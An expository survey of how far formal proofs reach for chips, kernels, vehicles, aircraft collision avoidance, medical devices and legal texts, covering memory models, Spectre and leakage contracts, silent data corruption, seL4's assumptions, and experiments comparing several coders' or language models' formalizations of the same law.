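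Sewell and colleagues had to work out the x86 model largely from experiments, because the manuals were ambiguous and sometimes wrong. In 2007 Intel published eight principles in prose with ten examples. The following year, Paul Loewenstein found a small program whose result on an Intel Core 2 Duo contradicted them. The principles also allowed an outcome that nobody had seen on a real chip. In Sewell and colleagues' 2010 model, a processor reads its own latest buffered write if there is one, and otherwise reads from memory. Its buffered writes reach memory in the order it made them. The model agreed with every test they ran. But one of the outcomes it allows occurred only 4 times in 3.2 billion runs, so not seeing an outcome is weak evidence that it cannot happen.

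Trying every possible test is also impossible. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025), a survey, puts the number of tests at about 10 billion for just two processors that each run five instructions chosen from ten types.

Tests on Arm chips contradicted the model much more often. In *Herding Cats* (2013), Jade Alglave and colleagues ran 9,761 small programs on them, and 1,500 produced outcomes that the model ruled out. Some of these outcomes came from a hardware bug, which Arm acknowledged, that could make a processor reading the same location twice get a newer value first and an older one second. The chips' designers said other outcomes were desirable, so the researchers changed the model to allow them. After this change, and with the known bug set aside, 31 tests still contradicted the model, and the researchers suspected further bugs.

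When a chip departs from a memory model, the error may lie in the chip or in the model, and deciding which requires knowing what the designers intended. Testing a physical theory is different because if a planet departs from its predicted path, the error can only be in the theory or the observation.

### Timing and Spectre

An ISA with a memory model determines which values a program can read but not how long each read takes. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A read from the cache takes a few clock cycles, while a read from main memory can take hundreds. An attacker who measures these differences may learn what another program has been doing.

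In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit the cache and the processor's guesses about branches. When a processor reaches a branch in a program before it knows which way to go, it guesses and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, so the registers and memory end up as the ISA requires. But the cache still holds data fetched during the wrong guess. That may include traces of secret data that the program would never have read in a correct run, and an attacker can recover them by timing later reads.

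A processor vulnerable to Spectre can still satisfy the definition of correctness above, because its registers and memory hold the right values whenever an instruction finishes. A proof of correctness would not have revealed the problem, since the specification did not require secrecy.

### Contracts about what may leak

After Spectre, computer scientists called for a new agreement between hardware and software, and *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) set out the first formal version. Such a contract lists what a chip may reveal about the programs it runs. For example, it might list the address of every memory access and the divisor in every division.

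Let C(σ) be everything that the contract allows to leak when the chip starts in state σ. Let A(σ) be everything that an attacker can observe, such as the cycle in which each instruction finishes. The chip satisfies the contract if, for all pairs of starting states σ and σ′ that differ only in their registers and memory,

C(σ) = C(σ′) → A(σ) = A(σ′)

If two runs look alike under the contract, an attacker must not be able to tell them apart on the chip. Reineke illustrates this with a processor that normally takes 32 cycles to divide but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. It satisfies a contract that reveals the divisor, and also a stricter one that reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. It violates a contract that reveals only the number being divided, because 0 ÷ 0 and 0 ÷ 42 look the same under that contract but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32.

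The programmer has to make sure that C does not depend on any secret. If the chip satisfies the contract, an attacker then learns nothing about the secret, and the programmer does not need to know how the cache works. The choice of contract matters, because every chip satisfies a contract that allows everything to leak, and such a contract protects nothing. No reasonable chip can satisfy one that forbids all leaks, since a program can always be written to run longer when a secret bit is 1.

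This property compares two runs, so no single run can violate it, as one could violate "no account is ever overdrawn". Checking it therefore takes more work, which has limited the results so far. By October 2026, researchers had proved that several small open-source RISC-V processors and a simple design that executes instructions out of order satisfy contracts of this kind. For BOOM, a more complex open design, they had proved that certain instructions are safe to use with secret data, but the method excludes all branches and memory accesses, even on public data.

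Outsiders cannot attempt such a proof for commercial processors because the designs are secret, and Reineke thinks current methods probably could not handle their complexity anyway. Researchers instead run pairs of inputs that should be indistinguishable under a contract and measure whether the chip's behaviour differs. They have found a leak in Arm's Cortex-A53 and several previously unknown ones in Intel and AMD processors. Cryptographic programmers had long followed rules against branching on secret data, using it as a memory address or passing it to an instruction whose timing varies. When written as a contract, these rules turned out to rest on a false assumption about modern processors, which can leak more when they execute instructions speculatively, before it is known whether those instructions are needed.

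Arm and Intel now offer modes in which listed instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has similar extensions. These guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution. Reineke considers it an open problem to state the guarantees precisely as contracts.

### Flipped bits and silent errors

These contracts still treat the chip as a digital machine in which every bit is 0 or 1. In main memory, a bit is an electric charge in a cell. A program that accesses one row of cells very often can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, although no instruction wrote to them. Researchers described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. Memory becomes more vulnerable to it as manufacturers pack the cells more closely. In an ISA, a memory location keeps its value until something writes to it, and the rules do not specify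 which locations are physical neighbours. Engineers could add a limit on how often a program may access a row, but they would have to find the safe limit by measuring chips.

A defective processor can also produce a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The Pentium's mistake was in the design, so every chip with that design made it. Silent data corruption usually comes from manufacturing defects in individual chips, so proving the design correct does not rule it out.

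Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, found that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres had defects that the manufacturers' tests had missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million corrupted data silently. Across eleven types of machine, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. It had not clearly improved in newer generations, and the true rates may be higher because the tests do not find every defective chip.

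In tests, the defective processors produced wrong outputs at a median rate of 820,000 per billion hours, or about one every 51 days for each chip. For defective AI accelerators that were training models, the median rate was about one every 45 days. If 10,000 accelerators included ten defective ones, each erring at that rate, the group would produce a wrong result every four or five days.

Better testing before use would catch only some of these chips. On one type of machine, a few days of tests after installation found 12% of the defective machines. Google found most of the others through later tests and by investigating suspicious events, but it found 10% only because of checks built into its software. Some chips also deteriorate. Of the defective chips that Google returned for detailed analysis, 29% failed manufacturers' tests that they had previously passed.

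Other companies report similar problems. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites Meta's figure of about one affected machine in 1,000. According to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Meta, Google and Alibaba still see such errors in processors and AI accelerators, despite extensive checks.

### A formal theory of circuits

To prove that a circuit keeps its bits intact, engineers would need a formal description of voltages and currents. Zhang and Pong's *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (November 2026) took a first step by formalizing a low-pass filter in Lean. The filter, a resistor and a capacitor in series, lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones.

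Even this small circuit is easy to specify wrongly. A capacitor's impedance, which measures how strongly it opposes an alternating current, is 1/(jωC), where ω is the frequency, C is the capacitance and j² = −1. At zero frequency the formula divides by zero, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The specified capacitor would then offer no opposition to a steady current, whereas a real one blocks it. Zhang and Pong therefore let an impedance be either a finite number Z, for which Ohm's law V = IZ holds, or an "open circuit", for which the current I is zero.

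From these definitions, and the condition that the same current flows through both parts, Lean proves that the ratio of output to input voltage is

H = 1/(1 + jωRC)

where R is the resistance. The theorem holds for every R, C and ω that is not negative, as long as the input voltage is not zero. Zhang and Pong call a circuit low-pass if H approaches 1 as the frequency falls to zero and approaches 0 as the frequency grows without limit. Lean proves that the filter meets this definition whenever R and C are positive.

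The definition of a low-pass filter does not specify which frequencies the filter blocks. With a resistor of 1,000 ohms and a capacitor of one microfarad, a signal at 1,000 radians per second keeps about 71% of its voltage. With a capacitor a thousand times smaller, the signal keeps practically all of its voltage, but both circuits count as low-pass. An engineer who needs to block a particular signal would have to prove a stronger property.

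The formalization assumes perfect components with nothing connected to the output, and it leaves out manufacturing tolerances. It also does not include transistors, so it is very far from modelling a memory chip. A proof about Rowhammer would need a model of how charge leaks between cells, with limits measured for the specific chips. Silent data corruption is even harder to cover, because a defective chip departs from its design in ways nobody knows beforehand.

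### The hardware assumptions of seL4

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. On some processors the proof extends to the compiled program. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they list what they take for granted:

- The processor works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
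- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct, and so is the code that manages the caches and the processor's store of recent address translations. If this code uses them correctly, they do not affect what the kernel does.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state.
- The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. The proof assistant cannot tell whether they missed one.
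- Devices that access memory without going through the processor are absent or do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false because the model leaves out timing, so the proof gives no protection against Spectre. Rowhammer and silent data corruption both violate the first assumption. If Google's figures are typical, silent data corruption alone makes it false for about one chip in a thousand.

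More proofs could remove some of the other assumptions. The developers had already verified an earlier version of the start-up code, and other groups have verified assembly code. No proof can establish that a particular chip is free of defects, but its owner can keep testing it, or run important calculations on two chips and compare the results. This comparison takes about twice as much computing and still assumes that the two chips won't produce the same error.

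## Safety proofs for vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

The seL4 kernel has run on an experimental helicopter, but its proof covers the software, not the flight. To prove that a machine stays clear of an obstacle, engineers need a model that combines the program with the motion it controls, which computer scientists call a hybrid system. The controller makes decisions, such as whether to brake, at separate moments, and position and speed change continuously in between.

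### Programs that contain differential equations

Differential dynamic logic is a language for describing hybrid systems and proving properties of them. Its developer, Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds the descriptions from six kinds of statement:

- x := e sets the variable x to the value of e.
- ?Q lets the run continue only if Q is true.
- x′ = f(x) & Q changes x according to the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.
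- α ∪ β runs either α or β.
- α; β runs α and then β.
- α\* repeats α any number of times.

Nobody knows when the driver ahead will brake, so a model can leave the timing open, and a proof must then cover every possibility. The formula P → [α]Q means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of the model α. A run can stop at any moment, so the formula also requires Q to be true at every moment along the way.

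KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for this logic. Fewer than 2,000 lines of its code have to be correct for its logical steps to be reliable, though it usually passes the remaining arithmetic to other programs, such as Mathematica.

### A car that has to stop

A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels a distance of v²/(2b). From 20 m/s (72 km/h), it stops in 40 m if b is 5 m/s² and in 100 m if b is 2 m/s².

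A controller also needs time to react. Suppose it decides at least every T seconds whether to hold its speed or brake. If it holds its speed, the car may travel another vT before the next decision, so it should do this only if the distance d to the obstacle is at least

vT + v²/(2b)

With T = 0.5 s, the two distances grow to 50 m and 110 m. In differential dynamic logic, one round of control and motion is

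((?(d ≥ vT + v²/(2b)); a := 0) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

If *car* stands for this program, the safety theorem is

b > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2b) → [*car*\*] d ≥ 0

The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true in every round. Here it is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car still has room to stop. If the car holds its speed, it travels at most vT in a round, and it does so only if the test showed it had that much distance to spare. If it brakes, d and v²/(2b) both shrink at rate v. The invariant therefore holds in both cases, and since v²/(2b) is never negative, d is never negative either.

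The theorem is true for every positive b, but the controller has to use a particular number. Suppose the engineers measured b = 5 on a dry road and the car is now on snow, where b is 2. At 20 m/s and 50 m from an obstacle, the controller may hold its speed for another half second and start to brake at 40 m. The car needs 100 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h), even though the program has followed its specification. If the engineers had entered b = 2, the car would have stopped in time, but it would also have to start braking more than 100 m from an obstacle on dry roads. On ice, b can be even lower than 2.

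### Collision warnings for pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration designed ACAS X to replace the collision-avoidance system that airliners already carry. It advises a pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If r is the horizontal distance in feet and h the vertical distance, the property to prove is that |r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100 at all times.

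ACAS X picks its advice from a table of scores so large that Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, did not try to verify it directly. They worked out the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe, proved these conditions correct in KeYmaera X, and then compared them with the table. The full model assumes that:

- the pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, which the ACAS X design sets at five seconds for most advice and three for strengthened advice;
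- the pilot then changes vertical speed at a minimum rate, usually a quarter of the acceleration of gravity;
- the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed.

Pilots do not always follow the advice of a collision-avoidance system. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the older system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice and one crew followed the controller. The proof for ACAS X, the newer system, does not cover a pilot who does the same.

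The comparison covered all 648 billion situations for which one version of the table stored scores, and took about eight days on a cluster of computers. Jeannin and colleagues counted a situation as a counterexample if the advice failed the proven condition and other advice would have met it. They found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion situations with no earlier warning. Many were harmless because ACAS X could correct its advice later, so the team proved a second condition that allows for a later correction. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained under that condition, depending on how quickly and strongly pilots were assumed to react.

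In one example, an aircraft climbs at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 600 feet higher, descends towards it at 1,500 feet per minute. They will pass in 20 seconds, with the climbing aircraft about 560 feet above the other if neither pilot acts. ACAS X advises the climbing aircraft's pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at the assumed rate, the aircraft gains only about 70 feet while the other descends 500, and they pass about 30 feet apart. ACAS X might still have changed its advice in time. Its developers had already found this behaviour in simulations and were correcting it.

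The counts may include counterexamples that are not dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The comparison checked only the stored situations, although ACAS X interpolates between them, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

Later work removed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) model the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They prove that one pilot can always avoid a collision, whatever the other does within certain limits. These limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the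 original ACAS X theorem to show how a proof for one formulation of the safe conditions can carry over to another.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

A self-driving car must also obey rules that legislators wrote for people. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated nine rules for German motorways into formulas, with help from court decisions and lawyers. The rules cover safe distance, unnecessary braking, speed limits, impeding traffic, stopping, overtaking on the right, reversing and turning, the emergency lane, and making room for merging vehicles.

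German law says that drivers must generally keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In slightly simplified form, the formula is

□(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬recent_cut_in → distance > v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + vT)

where w is the speed of the vehicle ahead and c is its braking power. The right side is the distance from the braking example minus the distance that the vehicle ahead covers while it stops. The word "generally" has become a single exception, for a vehicle that has just cut in. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formal version of the same rule to check driving decisions that a language model proposes.

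The law contains few numbers, so the researchers chose their own:

| Idea in the rules | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at no more than 10 km/h |
| Abrupt braking on an empty road | Slowing by more than 2 m/s² |
| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Impeding traffic | At least 54 km/h below the speed the car could drive |
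| Restoring the distance after another car cuts in | Within 3 seconds |

They also set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and T to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, the safe distance is about 7 m, but it would be about 27 m if b were 5 m/s². Some formulas miss cases that a judge would recognize. The formula for unnecessary braking accounts only for other vehicles, so a car that brakes hard for a deer on an empty road violates it. When Maierhofer and colleagues applied the formulas to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, 63% kept the safe distance and 37% obeyed every rule tested. These figures don't measure how faithful the formulas are to the law, because drivers break the real rules too.

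Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017, basing it on five common-sense rules rather than a statute. A car must not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The distance formula for the first rule requires a longer gap than the German one, because it allows for the car speeding up during its reaction time and then braking only gently.

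Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the rear car has a reaction time of half a second, during which it can accelerate at 2 m/s². If it then brakes at 5 m/s² and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the safe distance is about 34 m. RSS does not specify the reaction time or the acceleration and braking rates, so a regulator or manufacturer has to choose them. The rule about poor visibility also requires an assumption about how fast a hidden pedestrian might step out.

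Other projects have also needed numbers. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) divides 25 articles of Chinese traffic law into more than 90 clauses and gives them triggers and thresholds. According to *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a German project with a carmaker and a law firm instead defined many vague terms with one sufficient condition and one necessary condition. For example, the conditions might classify a gap of 60 m as safe and one of 5 m as unsafe, and leave the gaps in between undecided. This respects the open texture of the terms, but a car still needs a specific distance to keep.

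Some rules resist translation for reasons other than missing numbers. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, translate 20 rules about solid white lines into Prolog. The rules came from German court decisions. With the best of three methods, 15 translations were correct. All three methods failed on the same three rules:

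- If a lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, a driver must not start to overtake.
- Crossing the line does not in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking.
- A pedestrian who crosses the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

The first depends on why something is forbidden, the second on how two rules relate, and the third on what a person is entitled to expect, so none of them simply describes a forbidden movement. The model also produced terms such as "safe_distance" without defining a safe distance, and turned "stop until the light turns green" into a ban that left out the time condition. A newer model or a language with temporal operators might avoid the last mistake, but someone would still have to choose the distance.

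Rules can also conflict, for instance when a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a solid line. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes systems that rank the rules and relax the less important ones when necessary. People have to choose the ranking as well as the numbers.

### Pedestrians and pixels

All of these formulas take the distance to an obstacle as given, but a real car has to determine from its sensors whether there is an obstacle at all. For example, an automatic emergency brake may use a neural network to detect objects in camera images and a controller to apply the brakes. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million colour values, and a formal specification of the network would have to state which combinations of these values show a pedestrian.

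Nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, as a proof about the network requires. The definition would have to include a person on crutches and a child half hidden behind a van, but exclude a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. "Pedestrian" has a workable designation in English because people can recognize one, but the proof can't rely on that recognition. The difficulty is not specific to neural networks, because a hand-written program would face it too.

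Engineers can avoid part of the problem by specifying the whole car instead of the network. They require that the car never hit anything, then use the braking formula to work out what the network must do. At 20 m/s with b = 5, the network must report any obstacle ahead by the time the car is 50 m away. Missing a pedestrian at 150 m does no harm if the network finds them in time, and neither does mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist if the car brakes for both. Testers can therefore concentrate on images in which a mistake would cause a crash, for example by varying the position and brightness of objects in a simulator.

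But the braking proof now depends on the statement "the network reports every obstacle within 50 m". This statement is part of the domain knowledge K, and the evidence for it comes from tests. Researchers can prove that small changes to a particular image do not change a network's answer, but this does not show that the original answer was right.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

Another precaution is to check during operation whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. KeYmaera X can generate such a check, called a monitor, from a model and prove that the monitor is correct. Platzer distinguishes two uses. One monitor examines each of the controller's decisions before the machine carries it out and substitutes a safe action if the decision breaks the model's rules. This works even if the controller is an unverified neural network. The other monitor compares the machine's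 measured motion with the model's equations.

Platzer's textbook example is a dropped ball that never bounces above its starting height. In the model, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, which keeps the proof simple. A real ball loses speed, so it would fail the monitor's check against the model at its first bounce.

In the braking example, the speed should fall by at least bt after t seconds of braking. With b = 5, a car travelling at 20 m/s should slow to 17.5 m/s after half a second. On snow, where b = 2, it is still travelling at 19 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. By then the car is about 30 m from the obstacle and needs 90 m to stop. The monitor detects the false assumption too late to prevent the crash. It would be more useful for the car to estimate the road's grip earlier and increase its distance.

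A British government research programme also aims to develop such checks. Its May 2026 plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, presents run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence that can alert people to anomalies as they emerge.

### Barrier certificates for learned controllers

If the controller is a neural network, engineers can also try to prove that it is safe by finding a barrier function. This is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

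- B is zero or less in every starting state.
- B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves.

If all three hold, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. For the braking car in the earlier example, B = v²/(2b) − d is such a function. It is at most zero if the car has room to stop, positive if the car has passed the obstacle, and constant during braking.

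For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate B. Training checks the conditions only at sample states, so a separate step must prove that they hold everywhere. Ammann considers the approach promising because checking such a certificate takes far less work than finding one.

How large a system these methods can handle depends on the guarantee and the kind of system. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) obtains certificates that hold throughout a region of states for systems with random disturbances, but only up to five dimensions (the numbers that describe the state). A quadrotor drone needs twelve, for its position, orientation and the rates at which they change. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into the training, so that the certificate is valid once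 the training error reaches zero. It reports better results than earlier methods on most benchmarks, especially high-dimensional ones.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also handles high-dimensional systems, but only monotone ones. In a monotone system, a state that starts higher than another in every respect can never fall below it, so the proof needs only a limited number of checks at the boundary.

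Many of the more impressive demonstrations have no such guarantee. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that several learned barriers for groups of robots were never verified. One of them, GCBF+, comes with a theorem that any function meeting certain conditions keeps any number of robots safe, but nobody has proved that the trained network meets them. Even a twelve-dimensional certificate would take the drone's position as an input, and one that worked directly on the camera image above would need 1.8 million dimensions.

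### Surgical robots, pacemakers and insulin pumps

Safety proofs for medical devices also need a model of the patient, and how detailed it must be depends on the property being proved. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) includes robotic surgery among the early uses of differential dynamic logic. In 2013 Yanni Kouskoulas and colleagues studied a robot meant to keep a surgeon's tool inside a permitted region. They proved that the existing control algorithm was unsafe, then designed a new one and proved it safe. Their model represents the patient only as a set of boundaries in space, so the proof depends on those boundaries being in the right place.

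A model used to verify a pacemaker has to include the timing of the heart. In 2012 Zhihao Jiang and colleagues used a model checker to verify a pacemaker that stimulates both an upper and a lower chamber. One property they checked was that the gap between beats never exceeds a set limit, because the device sends a pulse if the heart does not beat by itself. Their basic heart model could beat on its own at any moment between a minimum and a maximum wait, so it covered many healthy and diseased rhythms at once.

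Limits on a pacemaker's timing are not enough to protect the patient. A signal can travel backwards from the lower chamber to the upper one, where the pacemaker wrongly registers it as a new beat and responds with another pulse. This cycle can repeat at the device's upper rate limit without exceeding it. To detect this, the model must also describe how signals travel through the heart.

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, a program that calculates insulin doses and a pump that delivers them. It must keep blood glucose within a safe range, and whether it does depends on how a particular body responds to insulin and food. In 2018 Taisa Kushner and colleagues fitted models to glucose and insulin data from patients. Each model predicted a range of possible glucose levels instead of a single value, and the team analysed every behaviour that the models allowed over five hours.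 Their conclusions therefore hold for a patient whose glucose stays within the predicted ranges, but illness or exercise might push it outside them.

Other researchers rely on simulated patients. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) tests run-time monitors on a simulator whose patient models come from ten adults, average age about 42, with type 1 diabetes. Ten adults are a small basis for conclusions about other patients, especially children.

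*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) explains that patients also operate their insulin pumps, often having to request extra insulin for meals. A safety proof for such a pump has to assume that they enter their meals correctly and then eat them. If someone requests insulin for dinner and falls asleep before eating, the pump can stop delivering more, but it cannot remove the insulin already delivered.

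## Experiments in which one text is formalized several times

A single team chose the numbers in most of the formal traffic rules, and another team might have chosen differently. Researchers have given the same text to several people or AI models and compared the results to find out how much a formalization depends on who writes it.

### Three coders and the Australian Copyright Act

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants separately translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. They had already worked together on a larger project of this kind. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) first reported the experiment, and *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a method for checking encoded laws. The assistants used Defeasible Deontic Logic, in which a rule has the form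 "if these conditions hold, then this is obligatory, permitted or forbidden", and one rule can defeat another.

In the first week the coders encoded four exceptions to copyright, which cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They could not talk to each other. On average, two coders' rules were 4.27% similar.

At the start of the second week, the coders met for two hours and agreed on a list of "atoms", the basic terms from which the rules are built. They then worked alone again, and the average similarity rose to 57.64%.

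Two coders who read a section the same way can still give its conditions different names, so the 4% similarity in their code probably overstates how much they disagreed about copyright. The meeting may not explain the whole increase, because in the second week the coders had a week's more practice and encoded different sections (on which works copyright protects, what rights it gives and what infringes them). Three people are too few to show how lawyers in general would differ.

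Even with an agreed vocabulary, the coders made different choices where the Act was vague or its grammar was ambiguous. Court decisions could settle some of these differences, but the coders had been told not to encode them. Other differences depended on the facts of future cases. *Explainability by design* (2025) reports later experiments with the same logic and adds a set of scenarios for testing the encoded rules by comparing their outcomes instead of how they are written.

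### Nine models and ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared decisions systematically. They asked nine language models to formalize ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, which produced 90 formalizations and 360 pairs to compare. Each formalization is a tree. Its root is the legal consequence, such as "this AI practice is prohibited", and its leaves are facts or legal concepts to be assessed. The nodes between them combine these with "and", "or" and "not".

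Two models rarely use the same leaves in their trees, so Claude Opus 4.6 identified the concepts that both trees share. A solver then listed every minimal combination of shared concepts for which the two trees lead to opposite verdicts.

Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the method with an invented rule. An organization may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The data must be deleted if "(a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure", and the rule does not specify whether one condition is enough or both must hold. Let b mean that there is a legal basis, p that the period has expired and e that the person has requested erasure. The two readings of when the organization may keep the data are

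A = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e),  B = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

If there is no legal basis, both give "no". If there is one, they give:

| Period expired | Erasure requested | May keep the data under A | May keep the data under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

The solver returns the two middle rows, and a language model turns each into a short story. For example, a story might describe a hospital whose retention period for a patient's records expired last month, but the patient has not asked for erasure. A lawyer can then decide, without reading any logic, whether the hospital may keep the records.

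Vernie and Grabmair excluded pairs of real formalizations with too few shared concepts to differ much, which left 304 pairs. In about half of these, both formalizations gave the same verdict in every case the shared concepts could describe. The other pairs differed on between one and 58,283 minimal combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's versions differed from those of other models in 71% of pairs and Qwen 3.5's in only 32%, but this doesn't show which model was more often right.

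Two versions that shared more structure were not more likely to agree. The correlation between the share of the two trees that matched and the number of disagreements was only 0.09. This can happen because changing a single "and" to "or" leaves the shape of a tree the same but can reverse thousands of verdicts. A reviewer comparing two formalizations side by side could easily miss such a change.

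The most striking disagreement concerned Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that categorize people individually by using biometric data to infer their race, among other things. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Suppose a company sells the police a system that infers race from faces but does not label or filter lawfully acquired data. Four models' formalizations allowed the system because they treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right. Four others prohibited it because they also required the data to have been lawfully acquired. The ninth model's formalization did not contain this choice.

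Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, so the even split reflects a real ambiguity. Some of the other splits might disappear if the models had more context, since they saw only the text of each article, without official guidance, court decisions or the definitions elsewhere in the same law. The matching may also contain mistakes, because Vernie and Grabmair could test whether Claude matched concepts consistently but had no answer key to check whether it matched them correctly.

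### Three readings of the Italian electoral law

A law can also be ambiguous when every word in it is clear. Coppola (2026) studied such a case in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, using the votes from Italy's 2022 general election. Of the 400 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, 245 are shared out in proportion to votes across 27 constituencies. In each constituency, a party or coalition first gets the whole-number part of its share. The leftover seats go to those with the largest fractions, excluding any that have already reached their national total.

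The law does not specify when to check whether a party has reached its total. The computer scientist Silvia Crafa had found three procedures that fit the text:

- **One constituency at a time.** Officials hand out all the seats in one constituency, including the leftover ones, before they move to the next.
- **Whole numbers first.** They hand out the whole-number seats everywhere, then go through the constituencies again and hand out the leftover seats, checking the totals as they go.
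- **One check.** They hand out the whole-number seats everywhere, check the totals once, and then hand out all the leftover seats. If a party ends up with too many, they transfer the surplus.

Suppose parties X and Y are each owed one more seat nationally, and the constituencies North and South each have one seat left. X has the larger fraction in both. If officials work through one constituency at a time and start in North, X wins that seat and reaches its total, so Y gets the seat in South. If they start in South, X wins there and Y gets the seat in North. Each party wins one seat either way, but different candidates enter parliament. If officials instead check the totals only once, after filling both seats, X first gets both and then gives up the one where its fraction was smaller, so the order doesn't matter.

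Coppola ran all three procedures on the 2022 votes. Going through the constituencies one at a time in reverse order replaced six deputies with six others. A thousand random orders produced 560 different outcomes, and in 29% of these orders the text had no rule for filling one or two seats. Assigning whole numbers first left two seats empty under the officials' usual order. An earlier electoral law that used this procedure had the same defect in 1994, 1996 and 2001.

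The election office uses the single check. Coppola's version of it matched 389 of the 391 official winners in the seats it covered, and the other two seats were among four that a parliamentary committee had placed under investigation. When it followed the office's usual order, this version elected four deputies whom the first procedure would have replaced.

Coppola does not argue that all three procedures are legal, and a court might well reject one that leaves seats empty or makes the winners depend on an arbitrary order. But the text alone does not settle the question, so the reasons for preferring the single check come from manuals, past practice and general legal principles. A legislature could easily remove this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity in the meaning of "vehicle".

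### Tax forms and held-out returns

Tax forms leave less room for interpretation because officials have already turned the law into numbered steps. In *Law And Order*, language models translated 26 US federal and state forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with one function for each calculated cell. The researchers used one set of completed returns to find and fix mistakes, then tested the programs on TaxCalcBench, which contains 51 returns that accountants wrote and the models had not seen.

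They compared several methods. A model could fill in the return directly, with or without a web search. It could translate the forms into a program once, or revise the whole program after seeing its errors, which is called self-debugging. The researchers' own method identifies the individual cells that are wrong and has the model rewrite only those. For tax year 2025, the percentages of returns with every cell correct were:

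| Model | Direct | Direct, with web search | One translation | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
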